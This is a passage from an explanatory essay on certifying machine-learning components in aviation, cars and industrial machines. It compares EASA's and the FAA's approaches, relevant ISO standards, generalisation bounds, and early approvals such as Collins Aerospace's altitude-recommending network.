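In step 4, EASA expects a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs. Statistical theory offers a simple one. Suppose developers choose among *N* possible networks and measure their error rates on *n* independent images. They can then be 95% confident that the chosen network's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by no more than

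√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n).

The taxiing network has about two million parameters. If each uses 32 bits, there are 2⁶⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln *N* is about 44 million. To limit the difference to one percentage point using the training images alone, the developers would need about 220 billion images, or more than 230 years of video at 30 images a second. Researchers have tighter limits for some networks, but using separate test images is much easier. If the test images played no part in choosing the network, *N* is 1 and about 15,000 images are enough. If the developers test 1,000 versions on those images and keep the best, they need about 50,000.

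This shows why developers have to keep the data sets independent. But the guarantee covers little. A margin of one percentage point is 100 signs in 10,000, and Pai's No Entry sign detector is allowed to miss only two. The formula also assumes that the images in service come from the same source as the test images.

Robustness covers small disturbances, such as noise from a sensor, as well as abnormal conditions. Developers can combine tests with proofs here.

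EASA studied these difficult steps in a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The final report covers representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms (EASA, 2024). Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis assessed methods and tools on aviation examples and proposed a general sequence of development steps for putting the W into practice. The project gives developers methods to choose from, but they still have to justify how much data is enough for their own aircraft.

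EASA also wants explanations. Engineers and investigators need enough technical detail to find the cause of an error, while pilots need information they can use in time. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, where it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that would exclude most deep networks, however they were monitored.

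### From European guidance to European rules

EASA set out these objectives in the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, and describes them there as usable, but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Until rules exist, EASA can write the objectives into the conditions for an individual project.

The concept paper uses two scales that are easy to confuse. Development assurance levels A to E measure how bad a failure could be. EASA's AI levels measure how much authority people give the system. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with a person who oversees it, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A display that guides a pilot through fog to the runway could be at AI Level 1 and still need assurance at Level A, if wrong guidance could cause a crash.

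Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service, and will not accept any constituent that includes Level A or B items. EASA also gives no credit to a learned component merely for being part of a larger system. A developer who adds a verified monitor and a fallback, as in the Simplex design, therefore cannot assume that the network will count as less critical.

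EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. They cover AI Levels 1 and 2, and EASA presents them as a response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning in service. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in operation and keep traceable records.

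These rules are not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general rules to specific areas of aviation, such as aerodromes.

In June 2026 EASA also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3. EASA accepted comments until 12 August. According to an unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new issue would let developers reduce the required assurance by one level if they show that the AI makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures.

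Such a rule would considerably change safety assessment, which traditionally examines only the accidents a system causes. Under the traditional approach, a warning system that prevents ten accidents a year and causes one needs the same assurance as a system that causes one and prevents none. Counting the benefit makes sense for passengers, but somebody then has to estimate, before the system enters service, how many accidents it will prevent. That is at least as hard as estimating how often it will fail.

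### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual products instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they work and begins with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also separates "learned" systems, which no longer change once trained, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Initial approvals will cover only learned systems. When a product involves a new question, the FAA and the applicant use a document called an issue paper to agree on the evidence.

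Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the emphasis on development processes in ED-324 and wants more attention to the deployed model itself. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- how closely the model agrees with the correct outputs in its data
- how it behaves inside and outside its ODD
- the error to expect when it makes predictions
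- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This position is surprising because the same regulator accepts DO-178C, under which developers provide evidence about their work and nobody measures a failure rate. This may be because hardly anyone would believe that a neural network that processes camera images is free of dangerous faults, however carefully its developers worked. But evidence from measuring the model is subject to the limits of testing, so it suits advisory systems better than critical ones.

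Starting with products also leaves other developers uncertain about what the FAA will accept. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 final report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry about cost as well, because a manufacturer may have to prepare separate sets of evidence for Europe and the United States.

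### Cars and industrial machines

ISO 26262, the car safety standard, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a programming error or a broken sensor. Its companion ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, as with the airbag that went off when the car hit a pothole. Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They improve the design to address known hazards and test widely to discover unknown ones.

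ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. A pedestrian detector can need all three documents. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary ISO document that may later become a full standard.

| What goes wrong | Where engineers find the relevant guidance |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the weights | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error stops the calculation one neuron early | ISO 26262 |
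| Low sun dazzles a camera that is working as designed | ISO 21448 |
| The network misses wheelchair users because few appeared in the training images | ISO 21448 for the hazard, ISO/PAS 8800 for its cause in the data |

The main addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a life cycle for the data, in which engineers specify, collect, check and maintain a data set much as they would software. It also covers how to derive measurable requirements for a model from the vehicle's safety requirements, analyse the model's errors and monitor it after release. Developers bring the results together in an assurance argument. Like the AMLAS method, this organises the evidence without setting one error rate that every detector must achieve.

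For machines in general, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it. The last column applies the definitions to familiar examples.

| Class | Do existing safety standards work? | Probable example |
|---|---|---|
| I | yes | the stopping-distance formula with three fitted coefficients |
| II | not fully, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties | a frozen sign detector with extensive tests and a monitor |
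| III | no, and nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough | a controller that keeps changing in service without fixed limits |

Engineers also consider how the system uses the technology. It may be part of a safety function, such as a network that decides when a robot arm must stop. It may serve only as a tool for developing a safety function, or it may affect safety indirectly. If it has no way of affecting safety, such as a network that counts finished products on a separate computer, its class hardly matters.

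The difficult judgement is between Classes II and III. One company may think that tests and a monitor make up for a pedestrian detector's missing specification, while another may disagree about the same detector. The classification doesn't settle the disagreement, but it makes engineers state which methods they rely on. The document is a technical report, so it contains only information and advice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the approach into requirements.

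### Is a deployed model just software?

The aviation documents disagree about what a trained model is once it is in service. In their August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe it as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". Qualified software may still have known problems, provided the developers have recorded them. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it.

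Suppose two companies submit taxiing networks with the same weights, but one has complete records of its images, labels and training, and the other has lost them. If a deployed model is just software, the two networks are equally good because they give the same answer to every image, and the evidence should come mainly from tests and proofs on the finished network. On EASA's view, however, the second company is missing part of the evidence.

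In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a Collins Aerospace representative describes how the company applies the first view in practice. It verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, and the representative says the pilot "doesn't care whether it's a neural network or conventional software".

EASA has the better argument about the lost records. Without them, the second company cannot show that its test images were absent from the training set, so its test score might mean very little. It also cannot tell testers that the training images included no wet runways, where it would be good to look for failures. Conventional aviation practice also supports EASA, since a company that had lost its requirements and reviews would struggle to get even well-tested code approved under DO-178C.

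But records of the process cannot replace tests on the particular network. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks that behaved differently on degraded images. A regulator who examined only the data and the training would have had to approve all of them or none.

The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. A sign detector can therefore be "correct", in the sense of meeting its requirement, and still miss a particular sign. One clear advantage of treating the deployed model as software is that a retrained network counts as new software and needs new evidence.

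In practice the two sides demand similar things. The FAA objects to ED-324 because it contains so much about the development process. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the fixed model that will run in service.

The difference would matter most for a model whose supplier keeps the training data secret, as many suppliers of large language models do. If only the finished product counts, a developer could try to qualify such a model through tests alone, but if the data and learning process count too, those tests leave a gap the developer cannot fill. The blog post on EASA's latest concept paper describes a compromise in which developers could use ready-made models for functions of limited criticality after careful evaluation.

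### What regulators have approved

The best-documented aviation case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at Level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its ODD, the data and the training. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several types of equipment.

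An agreement about evidence comes before a product's approval, so it does not by itself show that the network is flying. The network is also a favourable case because its developers can compare its recommendations with those of the algorithm it replaces. The FAA still did not accept that the network was only a small part of a larger program as a reason to relax the usual requirements.

A camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean would be a harder test. Its network looks for airborne hazards, from birds to helicopters, to help a single pilot in a small aircraft. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing later, still expected EASA's first formal AI approvals by the end of that year. Forecast dates for AI in aviation tend to slip, as those for ED-324 have.

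Progress to systems with more authority could be slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the Spanish flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at AI Level 2 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems whose decisions people cannot override.

Learned components already have far more responsibility on the road. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, and a mistake by their software could kill someone. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so Tesla could distribute its end-to-end driving network without a regulator approving it first. Medical regulators do approve individual products, though some, like IMVARIA's software for lung scans, advise a doctor who makes the decision.
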